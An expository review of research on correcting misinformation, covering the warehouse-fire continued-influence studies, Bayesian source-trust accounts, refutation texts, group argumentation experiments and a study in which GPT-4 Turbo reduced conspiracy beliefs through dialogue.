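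This gap can exist without anyone being stubborn. A voter may support a candidate for a dozen reasons, and learning that the candidate misquoted a crime statistic affects at most one of them. She may also have believed the statistic because she already trusted the candidate, in which case her support never depended on it. Nyhan and Reifler's flu vaccine result is more troubling. Believing that the vaccine causes flu seems like a direct reason to refuse it, yet the correction that weakened this belief also left the most worried respondents less willing to get vaccinated.

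Chan and Albarracín suggest that weakening a false belief slightly may not be enough to change attitudes or behaviour. That is plausible when a decision depends on how sure someone is. A person who goes from being certain that a vaccine is dangerous to strongly suspecting it may still decline the vaccine. But this explanation doesn't account for why worried respondents became less willing to get vaccinated. The vaccine experiment also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later got vaccinated.

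## Why does a corrected claim go on shaping people's reasoning, and does an alternative explanation stop it?

A person can accept a correction, remember it and still reason as if they had never read it. Psychologists usually study this continued-influence effect with a fictional story about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published the original version in 1988. Johnson and Seifert adapted it in the early 1990s to find out why the effect occurs and whether naming another cause of the fire prevents it.

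### The warehouse fire

Participants read a series of short messages about the fire, one at a time, and are not allowed to go back to earlier ones. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reproduces the full text of its version.

| Message | What the reader learns |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An alarm call comes from a stationery warehouse at 8:58 p.m. |
| 2 | A serious fire in the storage hall is already out of control. |
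| 3 | The night security guard smelled smoke and raised the alarm. |
| 4 | The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet off the storage hall. |
| 5 | Police Investigator Lucas has reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. |
| 6 | Firefighters describe thick, oily smoke, sheets of flame and intense heat. |
| 7 | Several explosions occurred during the blaze. |
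| 8 | Two firefighters went to hospital after breathing toxic fumes. |
| 9 | Workers put out a small fire on the premises six months ago. |
| 10 | The owner, who has insurance, puts the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars. |
| 11 | Lucas now reports that the closet was empty before the fire. |
| 12 | The storage hall contained paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers. |
| 13 | The fire is out, but it has gutted the storage hall. |

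Message 5 contains the false claim, and Message 11 retracts it. For comparison, some participants instead read in Message 11 that the two firefighters have left hospital, so they never learn that the closet was empty.

Participants then write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and fill in a questionnaire. Ten questions ask about facts in the messages. Ten others require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two ask whether the participant noticed any correction. A coder who doesn't know which version each person read counts the inferences that fit a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert's coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness in general, so even people who had never heard of the paint scored above zero.

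*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 30% of the participants in the 1988 study kept relying on the paint and gas after the retraction. Of those, 97% correctly recalled the retraction, so forgetting it can't have been the reason.

In their second 1993 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave 81 students a slightly longer version. After a bare retraction, one group read the usual list of stationery. A second group read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags near the bales of paper, and several emptied steel drums that the owner said he knew nothing about. A third group read about the rags and drums but had never heard of paint or gas. The table gives the average number of answers per person.

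| What the group read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Retracting the claim that paint and gas caused the fire had almost no effect by itself on people's inferences, although 95% of those who read the retraction remembered it. When people also read about signs of arson, which gave them another cause to replace the false one, they made nearly as few inferences about paint and gas as people who had never heard of them.

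The last column counts every mention of the paint or gas, in the free recall or the questionnaire, that the participant didn't contradict. The signs of arson barely reduced these mentions. Some participants may simply have been retelling the story, but Johnson and Seifert took the mentions as evidence that an alternative does not completely stop the false claim from influencing people.

### What might go wrong in memory

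Johnson and Seifert's explanation is that the retraction leaves a gap in people's mental model of the event. People build this model as they read, and in it the paint and gas account for the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. If they remove the paint and gas, they no longer have a cause for any of these. On this account, people prefer a complete model that is partly false to a correct but incomplete one. Arson gives them another cause, so they can give up the paint and gas.

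In their first 1993 experiment, with 61 students, merely reading about paint and gas wasn't enough to produce the effect, which supports the idea that the false claim must explain something. In one version, the closet was empty from the start, and the person who raised the alarm managed a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. When asked, 80% of these readers remembered what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences about paint and gas. People who had read that the closet contained paint and gas averaged 3.40 with a retraction and 3.88 without one.

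An earlier experiment with 64 students provides further support. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) placed the retraction either directly after the false claim or near the end of the story. People averaged 4.0 inferences about paint and gas after the immediate retraction and 3.5 after the late one, not a statistically significant difference. People who had never read the claim averaged 1.3. Those who saw the immediate retraction had not yet read about the explosions or fumes, so they couldn't have blamed the paint for these before the retraction. They apparently turned to a claim they had already seen retracted because it explained what they read next.

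A second account attributes the effect to retrieval. Readers store both the false claim and the correction, but a question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind more easily than the correction. Readers can still recall the correction when asked about it directly, so their good memory for it doesn't refute this account. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who received a detailed warning about the effect before reading the story relied less on the false claim, perhaps because they searched their memories more carefully.

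There is also evidence that an old claim can interfere with a new one. In *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), 133 students read short news stories, including one about an athlete who was going to sign for Boston but signed for Dallas. After a sentence about his "new team", they were shown a word and had to say whether it had appeared in the story. When the word came after 0.3 seconds, they were slower to recognise the correct answer ("Dallas" in this story) than in versions that mentioned Boston only in passing. At 0.85 seconds, this difference had disappeared. Such brief interference can't by itself explain what people write when they have plenty of time to think.

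The arson experiment fits poorly with the simplest version of the retrieval account. Of the people who read about both the retraction and the arson, 75% recalled the retraction, compared with 95% of those who read the retraction alone. Yet the readers told about the arson relied less on the paint and gas. Supporters of the retrieval account can reply that arson competes with the paint in memory, so a reader may think of arson first without remembering the retraction.

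A third possibility is that people store the correction but never properly connect it to the claim it corrects. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, describe two brain-imaging studies with conflicting results. In the first, brain regions involved in combining information showed unusual activity when people read a retraction, but not when they later answered questions. The follow-up found no such difference during reading and suggested a problem with memory retrieval.

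People tend to remember events in different rooms separately, so Sanderson and colleagues expected that changing rooms between a false claim and its retraction would make the two harder to connect, leaving people more reliant on the claim. They had 112 students read a news report, such as one that attributed an emergency landing first to bad weather and later to mechanical failure. Half of the students changed rooms before reading the correction, but this made no difference. In a second experiment, which used virtual rooms, changing rooms made people rely on the false claim less, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the new setting may have made the correction easier to retrieve.

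### When continuing to believe is reasonable

These three accounts treat continued influence as a mistake. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, object that this assumes the correction is true. A reader of the warehouse story knows only that one message said the closet contained paint and gas and that a later message said it didn't. How much she should still believe the first message depends on how much she trusts each source.

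Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a stationery warehouse kept paint and gas in a closet. She assumes that a reliable source always tells the truth, while an unreliable one is equally likely to say that the closet held them or that it was empty, whatever was in it. She thinks the first source is 80% likely to be reliable.

If the paint and gas were there, the chance that the first source would report them is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If they weren't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The report is nine times as likely if it is true, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, multiplies the odds by nine. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and her belief rises from 10% to 50%.

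A second source then says the closet was empty. If this source is reliable with probability *r*, the correction multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*).

| Chance that the correcting source is reliable | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the paint and gas after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1/39 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1/9 | 10% |
| 50% | 1/3 | 25% |
| 20% | 2/3 | 40% |

A correction returns belief in a claim to exactly where it started only if the reader trusts both sources equally. Experimenters usually call a correction perfect when readers end up believing the claim only as much as people who never saw it. But a reader who doubts the correcting source ought to believe the claim more than those people do, and one who trusts that source more than the first ought to believe the claim less.

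Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the second source usually knows what the first one said. Suppose the second investigator has heard about the paint and, if he is unreliable, would deny it nine times out of ten to protect the owner. If the reader still thinks he is 80% likely to be reliable, the chance that he says "empty" is 18% if the paint was there and 98% if it wasn't. When he says it, her belief that the paint was there falls to about 16% instead of 10%, although she initially trusted both sources equally. Her confidence that he is reliable also falls, from 80% to 69%.

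The warehouse story gives readers another reason to doubt the retraction. Oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes are more likely from burning paint and gas than from burning envelopes. If they are three times as likely with paint and gas in the closet, a reader whose belief in the paint and gas would otherwise have returned to 10% should end up at 25%. Arson with petrol-soaked rags and mysterious drums could explain much of the same evidence, so learning of it should lower her belief again. Both the gap account and the Bayesian account therefore predict that an alternative cause will help, so we can't use the arson result to decide between them.

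To see whether people reason this way, Madsen and colleagues gave 101 participants four short news reports, some of which contained a retraction. They also asked how likely reliable and unreliable sources were to make various statements. According to a model built from the average answers, people should still have believed the retracted claims to some extent. Participants' agreement with statements about each report showed the usual continued influence. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, they gave lower figures than the model implied they should. The researchers had to infer people's initial beliefs from a comparison group's answers, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact size of this gap.

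*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) gives a fuller analysis, at the level of individuals. Many accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few revised their beliefs as the model required. The Bayesian account may therefore describe what is reasonable to believe better than it describes how people reach their answers.

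Researchers who ask about belief directly also sometimes find no continued influence. For their 2025 paper *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado told 200 Americans that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that another prosecutor had denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about eight points on a 100-point scale after the accusation and returned to its earlier level after the denial. This happened whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party, the other party or no stated party. The rise was small, though, so there was little false belief that could persist. The Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* describes four more experiments by Sanna and Lagnado, in which people took account of how reliable both sources were.

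Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ask their questions. Someone who would call the gas cylinders unlikely if asked directly may still write "gas cylinders" when asked what exploded. If she distrusted the retraction, she should give similar answers to both questions. So distrust is a good explanation for people who openly doubt a correction, but a poor one for people who say they accept it but still reason from the false claim.

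### Explaining the event and explaining the mistake

Kan and colleagues compared two ways of strengthening a correction. One was to give an alternative explanation. The other was to repeat the false claim and deny it, instead of saying only that an earlier message was wrong. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had found no benefit from repeating and denying the claim, but Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky reported one in 2017.

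In each of the three studies, people read a series of Twitter-style messages about an event, such as a minibus accident, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different corrections. Two comparison groups saw no correction. One of these never read the false claim either, so the researchers could tell whether a correction removed the claim's influence completely.

Alternative explanations reduced continued influence in all three studies and on both measures. In some conditions, a correction that directly targeted the claim and gave an alternative eliminated the effect, so that people answered like those who had never read the claim. On one measure, people whose correction did neither of these things mentioned the false claim as often as people who had seen no correction. Kan and colleagues note that most other studies have found that an alternative weakens continued influence without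 eliminating it.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Desai and Reimers, 2018) reported a replication that found no clear benefit from adding an alternative explanation. In it, 78 Americans read the warehouse story online and typed answers to six inference questions. Both the bare retraction and the retraction with signs of arson reduced references to the paint and gas. The results were nearly three times as likely if the two retractions worked equally well as if one worked better, but that is only weak evidence, and the two groups had just 21 and 25 people. It is more surprising that the bare retraction worked, since it had done almost nothing in Michigan. The scoring was also stricter, because a general reference to flammable things no longer counted.

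The same team later tested a different kind of explanation, which told people why the false claim had appeared. In the first experiment, 365 Americans read the warehouse story as a series of tweets from an invented news outlet. One group saw no correction, one saw a bare correction, and two saw a correction that also blamed the false claim on either an honest mistake or a lie. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but there was no evidence that explaining the mistake or the lie improved on the bare correction. A second experiment had the same result. The first experiment didn't include people who had never read the false claim, so it can't show how much influence was left for a better correction to remove.

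Bush, Johnson and Seifert had tried something similar in 1994. Some readers learned that the warehouse had been expecting a delivery of paint and gas that never arrived, while others learned that the cans in the closet contained coffee and soda. These explanations worked only marginally better than a plain retraction.

Arson explains what caused the fire and perhaps the explosions, whereas a late delivery explains only why somebody thought there was paint in the closet. If the reader keeps using the corrected claim because she has a gap in her model of the event, only an alternative cause such as arson can fill that gap.

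Under the Bayesian account, explaining the mistake is more likely to work, because a reader who learns that the first source lied has good reason to disregard what it said. But she usually learns this from the person correcting the claim, and if she distrusts that person, she may not believe the explanation either. The null result therefore counts against the Bayesian account only to the extent that readers believed the explanation.

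The earthworm correction could go wrong in the same way. A chatbot might explain, courteously and at length, that people probably confuse earthworms with planarians, which can regrow from small pieces. This explains the mistake and may spare the user some embarrassment, but it leaves out what the user needs to know, which is why the severed tail wriggled.

This argument applies best to beliefs that explain something. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found that a false detail had less continued influence when it was peripheral to the story, and in Kan and colleagues' last study, how well the corrections worked also varied with the false claim's causal role. Someone who has misremembered the year a bridge opened probably needs only the right year. Counterintuitive truths are a different problem, because people who get them wrong often have an argument for the error rather than a gap in a causal account.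 Teachers have developed longer refutation texts to deal with such arguments.

### Which corrections work best across studies

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants. Misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected, but the effect was small (*r* = 0.05, or *d* of about 0.10) and barely statistically significant. The strong continued influence in the original warehouse experiments is evidently not typical.

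Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview or came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, people had heard it several times or the correction came after a delay. Walter and Tukachinsky see these results as support for the mental-model account, and the advantage of coherent corrections does fit that account well.

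The results about sources fit the Bayesian account at least as well. In the example above, suppose the reader thought the first source was 95% likely to be reliable instead of 80%. After a correction from a source she considered 80% likely to be reliable, she should still give the paint and gas a probability of about a third. When a source withdraws its own claim, the reader also doesn't have to choose between two people who disagree. The effect of delay is harder to reconcile with Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment, in which an immediate retraction worked no better than a late one.

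The 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking*, by Chan and colleagues, covered 52 comparisons and 6,878 participants. Where corrections were more detailed, they removed more of the false belief, but more of it also remained, which seems contradictory at first.

This can't happen within a single experiment if researchers measure both effects in the same way, because a correction that removes more belief leaves less. But misinformation can create more belief in one experiment than in another, as in this invented example on a 100-point scale.

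| | Short story, bare denial | Elaborate story, detailed correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief without the story | 20 | 20 |
| Belief after the story | 40 | 80 |
| Belief after the correction | 30 | 45 |
| Belief removed | 10 | 35 |
| Belief remaining | 10 | 25 |

The detailed correction is associated with both more belief removed and more belief remaining, even though it undid a slightly larger share of the story's effect (58% instead of 50%). The same pattern could appear in the real data if researchers tend to write detailed corrections for detailed, persuasive misinformation. Differences in how much people's answers vary could also produce it, because a smaller standard deviation makes both effects look larger.

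Some details may still do harm, for example by giving readers more of the false story to remember. Comparing experiments can't rule that out, because nobody randomly assigned which misinformation would receive a detailed correction. Kan and colleagues did randomly assign corrections of the same false claim, and people relied on the claim less when the correction supplied an alternative explanation. Their studies are therefore better evidence about what an alternative explanation does, although they don't show that every additional detail helps.

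## When does an explanation win people over to a truth that seems wrong?

The reasoning behind a misconception can seem quite sound. A fire feels hotter close up, so it seems to follow that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. Educational psychologists have spent decades testing a kind of text meant to correct such errors.

### Refutation texts

A refutation text states the misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. A text about the seasons might read:

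> The northern half of the Earth has its summer when it tilts toward the sun, because the days are then longer and the sunlight is more direct. Many people wrongly think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. The Earth is closest in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.

An ordinary textbook passage would contain only the explanation.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with another kind of text on the same subject. Readers of the refutation texts had more accurate beliefs afterward, by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.47). If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of refutation-text readers scored higher than the average reader of the other text.

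The effect of 0.37 is about half the *d* of 0.75 implied by Walter and Murphy's average for corrections, but the two figures measure different things. Here the comparison group also read about the subject, so 0.37 is roughly the extra benefit of bringing up the error and rejecting it. The benefit is further evidence against the old advice never to repeat a myth.

Danielson and colleagues tested 26 features of the studies, such as the subject, the readers' level of education and the length of the text, and found that none clearly affected how well refutation texts worked. They suggest that the texts may work because of their structure. But results varied a lot between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate disadvantage to a very large benefit. Some comparisons also relied on very few studies. For example, only five came from outside North America and Europe.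 Refutation texts help on average, but we don't yet know what makes one better than another.

The kind of test may matter too. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts through a fine-grained measure* (2025), readers of refutation texts gave better explanations in their own words than readers of ordinary texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions.

The leading account of why these texts work is Kendeou and O'Brien's Knowledge Revision Components framework. Its premise is that people never erase an idea they have learned, so a question about summer automatically brings the old idea about distance to mind. A refutation text presents the old and new ideas close together, so that both are active in memory at once and the reader can connect them. The explanation then links the new idea to other things the reader knows, such as that days are longer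 in summer and that Australia has its summer in December. The more links there are, the more easily the new idea comes to mind and the less the old one interferes.

The old idea returns when people are hurried, as we would expect if this is right. According to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, undergraduates who have to decide quickly whether things are alive make the same mistakes as preschoolers, counting moving objects as alive and living things that don't move as not alive. *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence* reports that teenagers were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements, even though the oldest had covered all the material at school.

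### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, usually with confidence, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

People get the wrong answer by splitting $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents, but the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, not a dollar.

| Ball | Bat | Total | How much more the bat costs |
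| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents | $1.00 | $1.10 | 90 cents |
| 10 cents | $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| 5 cents | $1.05 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

A listener who answered 10 cents can check the first row herself, without trusting the speaker, by subtracting 10 cents from a dollar. The difference is 90 cents, but the question says it must be a dollar. Algebra then shows that 5 cents is the only possible answer. If the ball costs *b*, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

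Someone who hears only "it's 5 cents" could do the same subtraction but has little reason to. She has an argument for 10 cents and none for 5, so she will probably conclude that the speaker got it wrong.

### Do people follow the argument or the confident speaker?

In a discussion, people with the right answer may change others' minds because they sound more confident, rather than because they argue well. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this with 42 students in Paris, who were given the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After answering each problem, they read a short argument from another student, with nothing to show how confident that student was.

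Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after reading an argument for the right one. None switched in the 35 cases where a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one.

The next experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married. Most people wrongly say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

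Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those 65 could then justify the right answer properly. Confident people were no harder to convince. Of the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the argument's wording persuaded people regardless of its logic. They changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "impossible to tell" correct. When people who had given that answer saw the old arguments, only one of 26 switched, compared with 21 of 50 on the original question. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the old argument for "yes" concerned a married person looking at an unmarried one, and readers could see that it didn't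 answer the new question. The result doesn't show how people would respond to a false argument written to persuade them.

The researchers then had 98 students in Neuchâtel solve the Linda problem alone and again in groups of three to five. After a few exclusions, 22% had the right answer alone and 63% after discussion. In 11 groups, at least one member had already found the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, a single person convinced everyone else. The researchers had excluded one group whose members rejected the right answer, objecting that "married" and "not married" might not cover everybody, widowers for example.

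In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimated how much group discussion helps with a standard logic problem (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

### Can the right answer spread through a crowd?

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave the bat-and-ball and Linda problems to 226 students in Lyon, in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Everyone first worked alone for a few minutes. Students in six groups then discussed the problem with whoever was sitting near them, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' written answers but couldn't talk.

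In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer rose about 2.5-fold every minute on both problems. In the silent groups, the odds rose by about 16% a minute on the bat-and-ball problem and 2% on the Linda problem, and neither rise was statistically significant. Seeing "5 cents" on a neighbour's sheet did little or nothing by itself. In one group that talked, nobody had the right answer at the start, and nobody reached it.

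Claidière and colleagues then used the Linda problem online to compare arguments with other reasons for changing one's mind. The table combines three experiments, so small differences in it don't mean much.

| What people with the wrong answer were given | Share who switched to the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| News that 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
| The same news, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
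| News that only 5 of 50 chose it, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters' word that it was correct | 39% |
| The experimenters' word and an argument | 78% |
| Another participant's incomplete argument | 22% |
| Another participant's complete argument | 50% |

A bare assertion convinced 39% of people when it came from the experimenters, who obviously knew the answer. But most of those people didn't understand why the answer was right. Only seven of the 22 who took the experimenters' word could give a complete argument, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also been given an argument. The assertion was also much less convincing when someone else repeated it. Twenty-eight people were told another participant's reason for the answer, which was that the experimenters had said so. Four of them switched, and none could justify the answer.

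Arguments lasted much better in another experiment, in which 423 people took part in chains of eight generations. Each generation read an argument written by someone in the one before, and the arguments were as convincing at the end of the chains as at the beginning. People seemed to work out the reasoning again and put it in their own words, and some wrote fuller arguments than the ones they had read. However, the researchers passed on only complete arguments for the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer would have spread without that selection.

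The researchers used a simple model to estimate how far the correct answer might spread. In each generation, 10% of people find the answer themselves and the rest hear one argument from someone in the previous generation. If a third of those who hear a correct argument accept it and can repeat it, roughly the share who did so with complete arguments in one experiment, the answer settles at about 14% of the population. For the answer to reach half the population, nearly 90% of those who hear a correct argument would have to accept and repeat it. If each person hears three arguments, 50% is enough. A good explanation may therefore convince many of its readers without changing what most people believe.

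### What the listener has to be able to check

Trouche and colleagues explain these results with conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986. The listeners must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. So an explanation wins listeners over when they can verify its steps.

Discussion can fail when these conditions don't hold. In one earlier study, schoolchildren gave more wrong answers after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which they had probably never learned. The children who were wrong may have had the better arguments, given what the group knew.

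A problem that Trouche and colleagues gave to French ten-year-olds suggests that checking the steps of an explanation isn't always enough to win people over. In the problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many people say €10, because he seems to lose €10 when he buys the stamp back for €80 after selling it for €70.

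On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which somebody had the right answer adopted it. On the stamp problem, only eight of 13 did, and the most confident child often won the argument. The children could all check that 160 minus 140 is 20. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with counting the €10 as a loss, so it didn't answer the argument of a child who believed in the loss. In a study of undergraduates, changing the problem to involve two different objects instead of one removed the apparent loss and reduced the share giving the usual wrong answer from 46% to 12%.

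The pairing of natural numbers with even numbers presents a similar difficulty. A doubter can check as many pairs as she likes and still object that a whole must be larger than its part. She also needs to learn that mathematicians gave up that rule for infinite collections because it conflicts with counting two collections as equal in size whenever their members pair off exactly.

These experiments used puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball, and few people care deeply about the answers. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that mathematicians quickly accepted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although it contradicted beliefs on which some of the most eminent of them had staked their careers. Mathematicians could check the proof, while most other people who believe the theorem have to trust them.

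The students also had a reason to listen, because the researchers had asked them to reach agreement. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion helps when people share an incentive but disagree. A chatbot's user may have no such incentive and can end the conversation.

### Claims that people must take on trust

A parent who notices signs of autism in her child a few weeks after a vaccination may reasonably suspect the vaccine. She can check part of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million children are vaccinated at some point in their second year, and that the parents of 12,000 of them first notice signs of autism during that year. If the vaccine has no effect and the signs appear evenly through the year, about 1,000 of those parents will notice them in any given month. Many families would then see the signs soon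 after the vaccination by coincidence.

This shows that coincidence could explain what she saw, but not that it does. To find out whether it does, she needs studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children. She can't recount the cases or inspect the medical records herself, so she has to trust somebody, however clear the explanation is.

People often change their minds when corrected. In several of the experiments described earlier, short corrections based on information from health authorities reduced belief in vaccine myths, at least for a while. But how much such a correction should change someone's mind depends on how much she trusts its source, as with the retraction in the warehouse story. She doesn't need to trust whoever explains the bat-and-ball problem, because she can do the subtraction herself.

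The evidence on refutation texts is mildly encouraging. Danielson and colleagues expected them to work less well on controversial subjects such as vaccination, climate change and evolution, but found no clear difference. The average effect on final beliefs was 0.46 for controversial subjects and 0.39 for others. But the controversial group was broad enough to include zoology and science education, and they didn't estimate a separate effect for vaccination. The analysis also wasn't designed to test trust. A reader who distrusts scientists may doubt a refutation text and an ordinary science text equally, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal that distrust.

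Some of the same researchers tested refutation on the safety of fluoride in drinking water, which readers can't check for themselves either. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) calls the approach promising. The team chose fluoridation because it is less politically charged than climate change or evolution, so the result may not hold for subjects where people distrust the experts.

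Refutation texts may not change people's attitudes even when they correct a belief. Across the seven studies that measured attitudes, the average effect was 0.08, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.28.

None of these experiments compared a claim people could check with a similar one they had to take on trust, so the importance of checking is an inference from separate lines of research. If it is right, it also matters for preference training. A rater who thinks the ball costs 10 cents can learn from a good explanation that she is wrong, and then reward the response that corrected her. But reading two responses can't settle whether vaccines are safe, so a rater who doubts that they are will choose based more on whom she already trusts and how convincing each response sounds.

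## What happens when a language model does the debunking?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a language model to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories in conversations that lasted about eight minutes. We would expect such believers to be especially hard to persuade with an explanation, because they can check little of the evidence themselves and many distrust the officials and journalists who have checked it. However, the researchers had instructed the model to argue against each theory, and a chatbot usually has no such instruction when a user mentions a false belief.

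### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The two studies included 2,190 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. Each person described one they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.

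About 60% of the believers then discussed their theory with the model, which had their reasons and rating and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and rated their sentence again after three rounds.

In the first study, belief fell by 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% in the comparison group, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. Because belief fell so little in the comparison groups, regression to the mean explains little of the effect.

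Someone who starts at 80 and drops by 20% ends at 64, so they still think the theory is more likely true than false. Some people dropped much further. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of those who didn't.

The researchers questioned the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and detected no change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't return had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, the fact-checks in the 2020 election experiments lost about half their effect within a week. Perhaps the conversations' effect lasted longer because people spent several minutes thinking about their own evidence, instead of reading a short text about somebody else's claim. This is a guess, because Costello and colleagues didn't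 compare the conversation with a short correction.

People with more trust in institutions and in AI changed their minds more. The effect was only about 6 points among those who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

A model that argues this well could also talk people out of true beliefs. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the change in their belief differed significantly from the change among other participants. But this group was so small that the estimate for true conspiracies is extremely imprecise.

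### The correction to the data

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

That September they replaced the files in the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original abstract reported 2,190 believers. The main result, a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, is unchanged. The more precise figures above come from the original analysis and may differ slightly in the corrected data.

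Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). That is more reassuring than a reanalysis, because new data can't contain the errors in the original data.

### What the conversation could do without

Several things in the 2024 conversations might have changed people's minds, including facts, politeness, personal attention and the novelty of arguing with a machine. The same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people in *Just the facts* (2025).

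| What the researchers changed | Did belief still fall? |
| --- | --- |
| They told people that the AI was trying to change their minds | Yes |
| They asked people to debate the AI | Yes |
| The AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its answers concise | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without giving any counterevidence | No detectable effect |

The conversation was ineffective only in the version without counterevidence. Friendliness, appeals to someone's values and thoughtful questions apparently weren't enough without evidence. The researchers also classified the model's tactics and found that only reasoning-based ones significantly accounted for the change in belief. That analysis is weaker evidence, because the model chose its tactics in response to each person. The experiment had roughly 160 people per version, too few to show reliably whether one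 successful version worked somewhat better than another.

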